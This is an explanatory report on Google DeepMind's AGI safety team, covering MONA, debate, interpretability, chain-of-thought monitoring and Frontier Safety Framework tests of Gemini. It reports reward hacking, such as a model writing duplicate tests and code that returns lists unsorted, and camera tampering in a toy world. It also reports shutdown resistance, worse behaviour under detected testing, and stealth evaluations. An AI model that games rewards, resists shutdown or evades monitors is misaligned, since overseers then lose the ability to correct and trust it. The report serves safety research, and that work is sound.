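His description fits most of the paper, in which AI systems mainly help people supervise other systems, but it fits the passage on superintelligence less well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects that automated researchers may have replaced human ones by the time superintelligence exists, and calls it "a key part" of safety that each aligned generation of AI should help align the next. So the critics are roughly right about superintelligence, which the paper largely leaves for later, but wrong about the systems it plans for in detail.

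Even for those systems, Zvi doubts that amplified oversight will work. He suggests testing it by asking people who can't program to judge computer code with an AI system's help. This would imitate the gap between people and a more capable AI system before such a system exists. Shah thinks that amplified oversight could scale to powerful AI, but the 2025 paper treats scaling it as an open research problem.

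### Whether Google would follow the plan

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, liked what he had read of the paper, which was mainly the summary. But he thought safety at Google DeepMind depended more on whether its leaders would accept moderately burdensome measures than on the quality of the safety team's ideas. A commenter on Zvi's post went further and suspected that the company would ignore or amend any safety plan that got in the way of building more capable models.

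Farquhar and Shah's *We're hiring! (July 2026)* says that ASAT has "significant leadership support". It is a recruitment post and doesn't say what the leadership has given up for safety, so it doesn't settle the question.

In the same post, Farquhar and Shah write that the approach "hasn't changed very much in outline" since the paper came out. The team now spends its time differently, and they expect more and more of its effort to go into applying the research. They think safety will soon depend on the safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned. They still regard alignment as the only approach they know of that might work for much more powerful systems.

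## Misalignment research in the AGI Safety and Alignment Team

ASAT carries out much of the 2025 paper's plan for misalignment. Its published projects include a training method called MONA, a form of debate between AI systems, and a long attempt to read a model's concepts from its internal workings. The team largely gave up this last project in 2025.

### How the team divides the work

In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar described six areas of work that deal mainly with misalignment.

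| Area, July 2026 | What the researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified Oversight | Help weak supervisors give good training feedback to stronger AI systems | Debate, MONA |
| Deep Alignment | Improve the training of current Gemini models in ways that should carry over to later ones | Training on artificial documents to instil good principles |
| Language Model Interpretability | Study a model's internal workings and investigate suspicious behaviour | A study of why Gemini resisted shutdown |
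| Alignment Evaluations | Test whether a model is inclined to commit sabotage | "Honeypot" tests |
| Agent Control and Monitorability | Watch and restrict AI agents in case they are misaligned | Research on the chain of thought |
| Causal Alignment | Develop theory about what observers can learn of an agent's beliefs and goals | A proof that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world |

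Frontier Safety, which was half of ASAT in 2024, deals mainly with dangerous capabilities, though Google's Frontier Safety Framework now also has a section on misalignment. Deep Alignment is relatively new, as is "stress testing", another area that Farquhar and Shah say they created because models had become more capable.

Shah and Farquhar write that a project in misalignment evaluation is usually either important or feasible, but rarely both. A test that a deceptive model couldn't fool would be very valuable, but they consider it close to impossible for now. As a compromise, the team uses honeypot tests, which take a situation from real use and give the model an opportunity for sabotage that a well-aligned model would be very unlikely to take. Shah and Farquhar don't expect these tests to matter for current systems or for superintelligence, but the tests might catch an early scheming model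 in between that is still bad at hiding its intentions.

### How the team chooses projects

Most ASAT researchers choose their own projects. In Google DeepMind's February 2025 hiring post, Shah described much the same rule as the old Alignment Team had used, with himself as the person a researcher has to convince. Frontier Safety assigns people to tasks somewhat more often.

Nobody on the team is simply told what to work on, but Shah guessed that his own views drive about half of its priorities, through his authority, his arguments and his colleagues' deference. He called the figure "completely made up".

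He prefers what he calls "roofshots" to moonshots. He thinks a lot of fairly obvious work would make AI much safer, and that the hard part is foreseeing the need for it and doing it well. In his view, a steady series of such projects achieves more than a search for one breakthrough, and usually sooner. He counts both MONA and debate as series of roofshots.

The team also favours work that suits an AI company, such as research that Google DeepMind will eventually want to use, or that needs large amounts of computing power, the weights of the best models or confidential knowledge. Shah used to think the team should do whatever seemed most important, because its researchers could do it better than most. He changed his mind because there was plenty of important work that outsiders couldn't easily do. When team members want to pursue something else, he is now more likely to suggest that they collaborate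 with or mentor outside researchers. About ten of them did so over the previous year, supervising roughly 50 people who produced around 25 papers.

The team was limited much more by staff than by computing power. Shah estimated that a modest percentage increase in staff would be about ten times as valuable as the same percentage increase in computing power.

He also listed six things he hoped the team would achieve by the end of 2025, and expected it to manage four or five. Shah and Farquhar later reported work that matches at least four: a published safety roadmap, tests of a model's ability to act stealthily, research on the chain of thought, and misuse filters that read a model's internal activations. Another goal was to show that debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic, difficult task. By July 2026 the team had not published such a result.

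### MONA and reward hacking over several steps

In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model act and rewards it according to the results. Reward hacking, which is much the same as the specification gaming in the 2025 paper, happens when the reward is slightly wrong and the model learns to exploit the error. Developers usually notice the bad behaviour and correct the reward, but this only works if they can recognise the behaviour as bad.

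Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, look for a remedy that doesn't depend on noticing. They concentrate on reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action makes a later reward easier to collect. Suppose a task has T steps, and r_t is the reward at step t. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to choose the action at step t that maximises the expected value of

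r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t) r_T

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The model therefore has a reason to prepare for every later reward, by fair means or foul. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it trains the model to maximise only

r_t + a_t

Here a_t is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. The optimisation is "myopic", or short-sighted, because the sum no longer includes any later rewards. The model can still learn long plans because the overseer looks ahead when giving approval, but only plans whose usefulness the overseer can see.

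One of the paper's experiments shows the difference. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved Python programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing code to pass them. It earned a reward for the tests if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Its reward for the code was the fraction of its own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character of code.

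In one problem, the model had to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote ten identical tests, each checking that the program returned 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 when given 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. It then wrote a program that returned any list unchanged. The tests were correct, and the program passed them all. The program was also eight characters shorter than one that sorts, which reduced the penalty by 0.016.

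The trick needs both steps. A repeated test does little harm if proper code follows it, and the lazy program would fail any test with an unsorted list. Ten copies of an easy test and ten varied tests earn the same first reward, r_1, but the copies make the second reward, r_2, easier to earn. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to write tests that maximise r_1 + γ r_2, which favours the copies. Under MONA, only the first reward affects how the model learns to write tests, so the copies bring no advantage. The model that Farquhar and colleagues trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

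The researchers ran each method ten times. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more of the training reward, but its programs did worse on separate, better tests. Both methods used the same feedback, so the other method's better results didn't come from better supervision. The setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, which they think subtly affected its learning.

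A second experiment used invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while their finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, a model that did not use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, even though a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect it.

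Farquhar and colleagues also used a toy world in which a program pushes boxes into a hole while a camera watches. The further ahead they let the program plan, the more often it tampered with the camera to collect extra rewards. When they started with a program that always tampered with the camera, training it with MONA made it stop. They also expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders in a simulated auction to collude. The bidders tried various ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

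MONA has clear limits:

- It can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that simply lists the expected answers.
- The approval must not depend on what really happens. When the researchers based it on the results that a frozen copy of the model achieved from the same point, reward hacking returned.
- It may cost performance. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that baffled expert Go players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would hardly have approved it in advance.

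MONA removes a model's incentive to prepare such hacks, but the model might still stumble on one or pursue one for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems, where better monitoring should be enough. They developed it for AI whose plans people can no longer follow, and they expect to need other safeguards there too.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

MONA limits a model to plans its overseer can judge, whereas debate is meant to help the overseer judge more. In the original 2018 proposal, two AI systems break a hard question into easier ones until they reach one that a person can settle.

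For example, one system might write a large change to a program while another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system cites the documentation of a software library to defend the function, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version in a minute without reading the whole program.

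A dishonest debater can win by splitting an easy question into ones that are impossible to answer. Computers can quickly test whether a large number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two enormous primes. The debater divides all smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent can use the quick test to learn that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which. The opponent has to pick one range to challenge, will most likely pick one that really contains no factor, and so loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose spontaneously in earlier experiments on debate.

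*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which Irving worked on after he left DeepMind, changes the opponent's role. The "prover" still splits the question into smaller claims, but the opponent, now the "estimator", only gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If the debate continues, the prover splits that claim in turn, and human judgement settles the last claim.

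A single round with ten claims shows why this helps. Suppose one claim is false and neither side knows which. The estimator says that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. The prover picks one at random and says that 90 per cent is too low. The prover's reward is the truth (1 or 0) minus the estimate, so nine times out of ten the prover gains 0.1, and one time out of ten loses 0.9. The average is

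0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover gains nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't locate. If it could identify all ten claims as true, it would gain 0.1 every time.

However, the estimator can also use vague doubt against an honest prover. If a conclusion needs all ten claims to be true, the estimator can estimate that exactly one of them is false, without identifying which. The conclusion then looks certain to be wrong, although each separate estimate is off by only 0.1. To limit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument, and the ten-claim argument has a ρ of 10.

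The paper's example of a sturdier argument is a review of medical studies, two-thirds of which find that a drug works. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. With ε at 1/4, the probability that the conclusion fails could be as high as 1, so ρ is 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, made of claims it can answer, can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) when the argument has d levels. They also prove that a prover that answers only a fraction s of questions correctly can expect at most s/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error, if the estimator plays well. The estimator can play well using computation comparable to the prover's. A developer could therefore tell from the average reward whether training had succeeded.

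With three levels and a ρ of 4, the proofs guarantee a reward of only 1/256, and with a ρ of 10, only 1/10,000. The bound on the estimator's work also grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level. That expression equals 128 for two claims and more than ten billion for ten. The work might be much less in practice, but the guarantee is only useful for small q. The method also rejects true conclusions supported only by fragile arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish such arguments from dishonest ones.

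An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. The theorem describes what could happen with players that learn the game well, but doesn't show that real models would learn it.

Most of ASAT's work on oversight now consists of debate experiments, none of which it had published by July 2026. It has published a study of people who check facts with an AI system's help. According to Shah and Farquhar's summary, the evidence the system found helped people a lot, but when they also saw its reasoning and confidence, they sometimes trusted it too much and became less accurate. Debate could have the same problem, because it ends with a human judge.

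### Sparse autoencoders and the change of course

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Individual numbers in these lists rarely have a clear meaning. Researchers have tried to translate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large catalogue:

x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n

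Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a pattern, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the given text. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many patterns at once, so nearly all the f values are zero. Researchers then look at which texts activate a pattern and try to name it. One pattern might respond to mentions of cake and another to requests for instructions.

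Many people hoped that SAEs would provide a complete list of a model's concepts, perhaps including dangerous ones that nobody had thought to look for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in its first progress update that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to understand them better. ASAT was still concentrating on SAEs in August 2024.

The team then tried to use SAEs for practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, especially requests unlike those in the training data. They compared the SAEs with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. The probes needed little compute and worked very well, and the SAEs did worse. Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritize basic SAE research for the time being.

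Further tests were no more encouraging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), including Neel Nanda, who leads ASAT's interpretability team, tested SAEs under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAEs at first seemed good at finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers reported that classifiers built on SAEs didn't consistently beat simpler alternatives.

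Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, doubted that the harmful-intent test showed much about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier handle unfamiliar requests. In his view, the test examined whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts. Another commenter noted that a probe trained directly on the activations has an advantage, because an SAE loses some information when it reconstructs them.

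These are reasonable objections to treating one test as decisive, but Nanda had other reasons for changing course. In his reply to Marks, he listed several failed applications, including attempts to make a model forget something. SAEs also missed some concepts and often failed to respond to others. He thought it would be easier to find a use for SAEs if they were as good as people had hoped. He still considers them useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model, and the team has since released a new set for outside researchers.

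Late in 2025 the team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its researchers had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and were working directly on problems that matter for AGI safety. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which are problems they can test on today's models that resemble those they expect later. In Google DeepMind's summary of the method, a researcher should start with the simplest tools, such as asking the model or reading its chain of thought, and invent something new only when those fail. Curiosity-driven research is still welcome, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result.

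*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work by the AI company Anthropic on models that detect when they are being tested. In that work, a simple adjustment to the models' activations was more effective than complicated methods. In an interview with Wiblin, Nanda said the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead, because he sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI system is thinking.

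The pragmatic approach could miss discoveries whose use nobody can foresee. Interpretability may still strengthen both training and monitoring, as hoped in the 2025 paper. But if Nanda is right, developers can't count on one day being able to confirm that a model's aims are good by inspecting its internals.

### A case of apparent self-preservation

The interpretability researchers also do what they call model forensics. They investigate suspicious behaviour to find out whether the model had bad intentions or something more ordinary went wrong.

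In one case, Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models simple tasks and warned them that their machine might be shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown, which looked like a drive for self-preservation.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in Palisade's setting. It concluded that the model took finishing its task to be its main goal and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. When the researchers added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. A model with a strong desire to survive would presumably have kept resisting, so the result favours the ordinary explanation that the model was trying to finish its task.

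This explanation fits Gemini better than it fits some other models. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, in one case telling the model that allowing the shutdown should come before "literally any other instruction". It reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* that such wording reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't always end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covered more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found large differences between them. Both the clarity and the position of the instruction mattered. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions.

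The ordinary explanation is still a cause for concern. Theorists have long argued that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A model that resists shutdown to finish some arithmetic fits this argument quite well, even if it doesn't care about its own survival. Clear instructions are enough to prevent this only as long as the model's goals come from its instructions.

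In another case, the team found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it detected that it was being tested. Shah and Farquhar write that the model interpreted the test as a measure of its strategic ability rather than its alignment. Here too, someone who saw only the behaviour might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Why the team wants a readable chain of thought

The shutdown study was possible because Gemini wrote its reasoning in words people could read. ASAT wants future models to keep doing this for as long as possible.

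Shah and Farquhar recall that when the team began to study the subject, most people they heard from thought the chain of thought was useless for safety because it is often "unfaithful", meaning that it doesn't match how the model reached its answer. The two agreed that this happens, but mostly on easy questions. A model can name the capital of France without written reasoning, so what it writes may have little to do with the answer. But in a long calculation, the model has to keep its intermediate results somewhere. If it can't do the task without writing, what it writes must contain information about how it does the task.

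This matters for safety because many of the most worrying kinds of misalignment would require difficult reasoning. Planning to deceive a developer over several weeks, for example, is more like doing a long calculation than naming a capital. The team reported that its experiments supported this argument. With researchers from other organisations, it also published a paper in which they urged developers to preserve readable reasoning. Shah and Farquhar believe this work changed many people's minds, though they are judging their own influence.

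The argument shows only that the information is there, and people might still be unable to understand it. Models currently reason in ordinary language because they learned from human writing, and careless training could make them do so less. ASAT has therefore studied when a developer can safely train on the chain of thought. The MONA experiments are also relevant, since Farquhar and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can make its reasoning less transparent.

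New designs could also let a model do more of its thinking in activations, removing the need for written reasoning. The team has proposed a measure called "opaque serial depth", roughly how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything readable. The team has applied these ideas to DiffusionGemma, a Google model that produces text differently from most language models.

Readable reasoning also supports ASAT's work on monitoring and control, in which the team helps Google's security staff watch the AI agents the company uses internally. Farquhar and Shah expect to spend more time preparing for models whose reasoning people can't read.

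### From distant systems to Gemini

In 2024 ASAT mostly avoided the everyday work of making current models safe, but by July 2026 it had partly changed its mind. Shah and Farquhar write that they are now in the "midgame" and focus more on getting their research into Google's products.

They give three reasons for the change. Current models are probably similar to the first systems that could greatly speed up AI research, so progress on aligning current models may carry over to those systems. Some choices made now may also persist, as reasoning in plain language has. Finally, progress might be so fast that a Gemini model released fairly soon does the research itself, in which case that model would need to be aligned.

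Deep Alignment came out of this reasoning. Its members look for projects likely to help with later systems, then work with the Gemini teams to put the results into production. For instance, they have studied which parts of Gemini's later training produce its safety properties.

In a recruitment post, Farquhar and Shah admit that their focus on future systems probably made them "late on impactful opportunities with present AI systems". Their example is work inspired by the persona selection model, roughly the idea that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text and that later training selects one of them. On this view, developers could learn a good deal about alignment by studying the character of today's assistants.

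The team still holds its older view. In the same post, Farquhar and Shah write that much of the work on current systems won't apply to the ones that pose significant risks, and they still present MONA, debate and honeypots as typical of their approach. This is hard to reconcile with the case for Deep Alignment unless the team can tell in advance which results will carry over. They narrow the gap by explaining that the systems they usually have in mind are roughly as intelligent as humans, not superintelligent, and gain their advantage from things like speed.

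So far, the projects have reached products to very different degrees. MONA's inventors don't recommend it for current models, and the team has not yet published its debate experiments. The interpretability researchers, after giving up most of their work on SAEs, helped build the probes that Google now uses against misuse of Gemini. Such practical work also brings lasting duties, and the team writes in a footnote to the forum copy of Google DeepMind's July 2026 hiring post that these leave it less free than before to adapt its work to the people it hires.

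## Dangerous capabilities: the Frontier Safety Framework and the tests of Gemini

The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is Google's policy for finding out whether its strongest models could contribute to severe harm and for deciding what must happen before it releases them. The Frontier Safety half of ASAT led this work when Google published the first version in 2024. The policy mostly covers dangerous capabilities, but since 2025 it has also covered misalignment.

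### From a threat to a threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 of the policy. It covers four domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale
- machine learning research and development (ML R&D), together with misalignment

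For each domain, Google's staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm. They then determine the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so, which they call a critical capability level (CCL). In the cyber domain, for example, a model reaches the level if it helps people with high-impact attacks enough to cause a severe increase in expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI.

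The company calls its dangerous-capability tests "early warning evaluations". For each CCL it also sets an alert threshold somewhat below the level itself. Suppose that a model would reach the CCL at a score of 80 on some test, and that models typically gain 15 points between one full assessment and the next. An alert at 65 or lower would then warn the company before a model could pass 80 unnoticed. (The numbers are invented, and real thresholds can also depend on expert judgement.)

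Google fully assesses each new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. For later versions, staff check whether the model has become materially more capable, and repeat the assessment only if it has. Google has so many models that choosing which to assess takes work. Shah and Farquhar write that ASAT worked with the research organisation Epoch AI on a way to combine many benchmarks into one rough measure of ability, which helps identify the models that most need testing.

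When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. But if they conclude that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, they may move the threshold instead. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy. It also allows the company to respond to a warning by changing what triggers one, and outsiders would need to see the thresholds to tell whether the change was justified.

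### Safeguards and the decision to release

The FSF recommends how well a model's weights should be protected from theft at each CCL, using a scale from the research institute RAND. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs, which is RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can do the whole job of a Google research team. Google DeepMind doesn't recommend a higher level for the cyber domain because defenders can adapt to a stolen model and stricter security would slow innovation.

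The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes Security Level 2+ as a commitment, but under the policy's wording, Google may accept a lower level if it judges that level adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models no better.

Other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its use, limit what the model will do after release. In the three misuse domains, these safeguards are required only before an external release. If a model reaches a level for ML R&D or misalignment, they are also required before "high-risk" use inside Google, such as automating AI research, because a misaligned model could do damage without being released.

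Staff then assess the risk that remains. If the model has reached a CCL, they must also write a safety case, an argument others can check that the severe risks are now acceptable. When assessing misuse, staff may consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's model gives attackers the same help and has weaker safeguards, Google's release adds little risk. That reasoning is correct for each company individually, but if every developer used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of the problem, writing that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

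Under version 3.1, "the appropriate governance function" makes the final decision. The policy doesn't specify which body this is, and describes the company's governance only as a structure with legal, compliance and safety reviews. Version 2.0 named examples of the bodies that would approve response plans, including an AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, which had reviewed DeepMind's models since before the merger. Google may consult outside experts and governments, but the policy gives none of them a veto.

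### Four versions in two years

The tests are slightly older than the Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which DeepMind researchers published in March 2024, examined the first Gemini models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, "self-proliferation" (whether a model could copy itself and keep running without help) and reasoning about itself. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities, but they did find some early signs of them. ASAT later ran tests from this suite on Gemini 1.5 and on Gemma 2, a model whose weights Google made public.

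| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Critical capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Clearer safeguards for each level, and a section on misalignment |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation, sharper definitions of the levels, and more detail on risk assessment |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked capability levels, Security Level 2+, and a joint domain for ML R&D and misalignment |

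This report takes the domains of version 1.0 from *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. Critics complained at the time that this version committed Google to nothing. ASAT agreed, but replied that the science was too young for commitments and that what mattered was whether the company did the work. The team was still working out which safeguards each level should require.

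Google had already used the Frontier Safety Framework on Gemini 2.0 when version 2.0 of the framework appeared, according to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025). Version 2.0 added a section on misalignment that was about deceptive alignment. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* lists detection and monitoring among the section's remedies. Shah and Farquhar say that no other company had put such a section in a framework of this kind. They distinguish it from rules about autonomy or automated AI research, which cover what a model can do by itself but not whether it might work against the people in charge.

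In version 3.0, the company narrowed the definitions of its critical levels because it wanted to pick out the threats that called for the strictest governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). This left a gap below those levels, which version 3.1 partly fills with tracked capability levels (TCLs) for risks of significant but not severe harm. There are two TCLs so far. A model reaches the CBRN TCL if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks on this smaller scale.

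The other TCL concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. In version 3.0, almost the same words defined an exploratory critical level, and the company had no fixed criteria for accepting the risk of a model that reached it. Google now has such criteria, and a model at the tracked level must undergo periodic risk assessments, including of its use inside the company. However, the threshold is now in a category with lighter obligations.

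Version 3.0 also had a second, higher level for misalignment, at which a model could undermine human control even while people monitored its written reasoning. Version 3.1 has no direct equivalent. Google now expects misalignment to become a severe risk around the point where models can accelerate or automate AI research, so it sets its critical levels there. This is reasonable if models develop the ability to evade monitors and the ability to do AI research together. If a model learned to evade monitors first, the policy would classify it only as a significant risk.

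Version 3.1 was the newest on Google DeepMind's public list in July 2026, and the company's October 2026 safety report still uses the tracked levels.

### The results for Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies version 3.0 of the framework to Gemini 3 Pro, the company's best model in November 2025. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached none of the critical capability levels and that the company could release it. Shah and Farquhar say where several of the tests came from.

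| Domain | Main tests | Result | Critical level reached? | Source of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Exam questions, open questions, red teaming by experts | Accurate answers, but rarely new or detailed enough to act on | No | Google and outside groups |
| Cyber | 12 hard challenges and 13 more realistic ones | Solved 11 of 12 and 0 of 13; alert threshold reached | No | A partner team of ASAT, with an outside firm |
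| Harmful manipulation | Simulated conversations and a study with human participants | No significant gain in effectiveness over Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | A partner team of ASAT |
| ML R&D | Five research tasks from the public benchmark RE-Bench | Well below the alert threshold | No | Outside researchers |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 11 tests of situational awareness and 4 of stealth | Passed 3 of 11 and 1 of 4 | No | ASAT |

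### CBRN threats

In this domain, the testers wanted to know how much more a person with modest resources could do with Gemini than with a web browser. Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run. A low score suggests that a model would be of little use to an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that it would be useful, because someone can know the facts and still lack the practical skill. Gemini 3 Pro improved on a set of biology questions but showed no significant change on a set about solving problems in virology laboratories.

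Experts also asked the model open questions and took it through detailed scenarios, comparing its help at each stage with what they could find online. They found that its main benefit was saving time. Its answers on nuclear topics were generally accurate and usable, but contained little that wasn't already public. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks reported that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for people with technical training, but was of minimal use to others and sometimes made them do worse. For radiological and nuclear risks, outside testers rated the potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades from minimal to catastrophic.

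None of this directly shows what an amateur could do in a laboratory, so the company also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. Some novices in the trial had language models to help with physical lab work, and others had only the internet. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it provides only indirect evidence about the newer model.

The CBRN results are harder to interpret. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold, and at first the company couldn't rule out that it had reached the CCL as well. Further analysis convinced the staff that it hadn't. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some of the biology questions and about as well on virology. It still did not reach the alert threshold, because version 3.0 of the framework had switched from measuring a model's ability alone to estimating how much additional harm that ability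 would probably cause. The new measure is closer to what matters but depends more on judgement, since Google DeepMind describes its own estimates of harm as "highly uncertain". The company kept the CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

### Cyberattacks

To define the danger, Google DeepMind's researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous fifteen years. They divided each attack into stages and asked experts how much effort each stage had taken and how much of it AI might automate. For example, if an attack takes 100 days of skilled work, 40 of them spent writing software, a model that halves the time spent writing software reduces the total to 80 days. A large enough reduction would let many more people carry out such attacks.

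The tests use practice computer systems in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in many attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. If its chance of success in one attempt is p, its chance of solving the challenge in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt has about an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and 78 per cent in 75. Counting one success as a pass therefore shows whether the model can do a task at all, not whether it can do it reliably. This suits a safety test, because an attacker may also be able to try many times, but it makes models harder to compare. Google DeepMind gave its Gemini 2.0 models only 10 to 30 attempts, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro extra tools, including web search.

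Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. It found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11, but the testers counted both after concluding that it could probably have solved them without the shortcuts. The company had expected this set to become too easy for its models, so it had commissioned 13 harder challenges that imitate complete multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them.

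The conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was above the alert threshold but below the CCL depends heavily on these 13 failures, which are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that completes four of an attack's five stages gets the same score as one that fails at the first, yet a human attacker could do the missing stage and still save a lot of work. Since the CCL is about how much help a model gives, partial results would be more informative. The company called its results on the new set preliminary and hoped to publish more about them. Outside testers broadly agreed with the company's view, finding that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones.

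### AI research

RE-Bench has seven machine learning research tasks, each of which would take a human engineer several hours. Google DeepMind left out two that need internet access. It gave Gemini 3 Pro 16 two-hour attempts at each remaining task and, for most tasks, counted the best result. The model scored roughly twice as high as its predecessors on two tasks and about the same on the rest.

The company has two CCLs in this domain. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any team at Google that tries to improve AI, at a similar cost. It reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially. Under this wording, a model can reach the acceleration level only after people have used it for some time, so a test before release can only suggest whether it will. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 3 Pro was unlikely to speed up progress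 that much, because it still did poorly on RE-Bench and researchers' real work is much more varied than the benchmark's tasks.

Google can also judge how useful Gemini is for AI research by watching how fast its own research is going, which may be better evidence than benchmarks. In the other domains, an attacker might put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the testers did, but Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff to use Gemini for AI research.

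### Stealth and situational awareness

The misalignment tests measure a model's ability to work against its developers without getting caught, not its inclination to do so. ASAT researchers had argued that a model could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions only if it had a basic understanding of its situation and was as stealthy as the best humans. If a model lacks either ability, its developer has a fairly strong argument that it is safe for now, even without knowing its aims.

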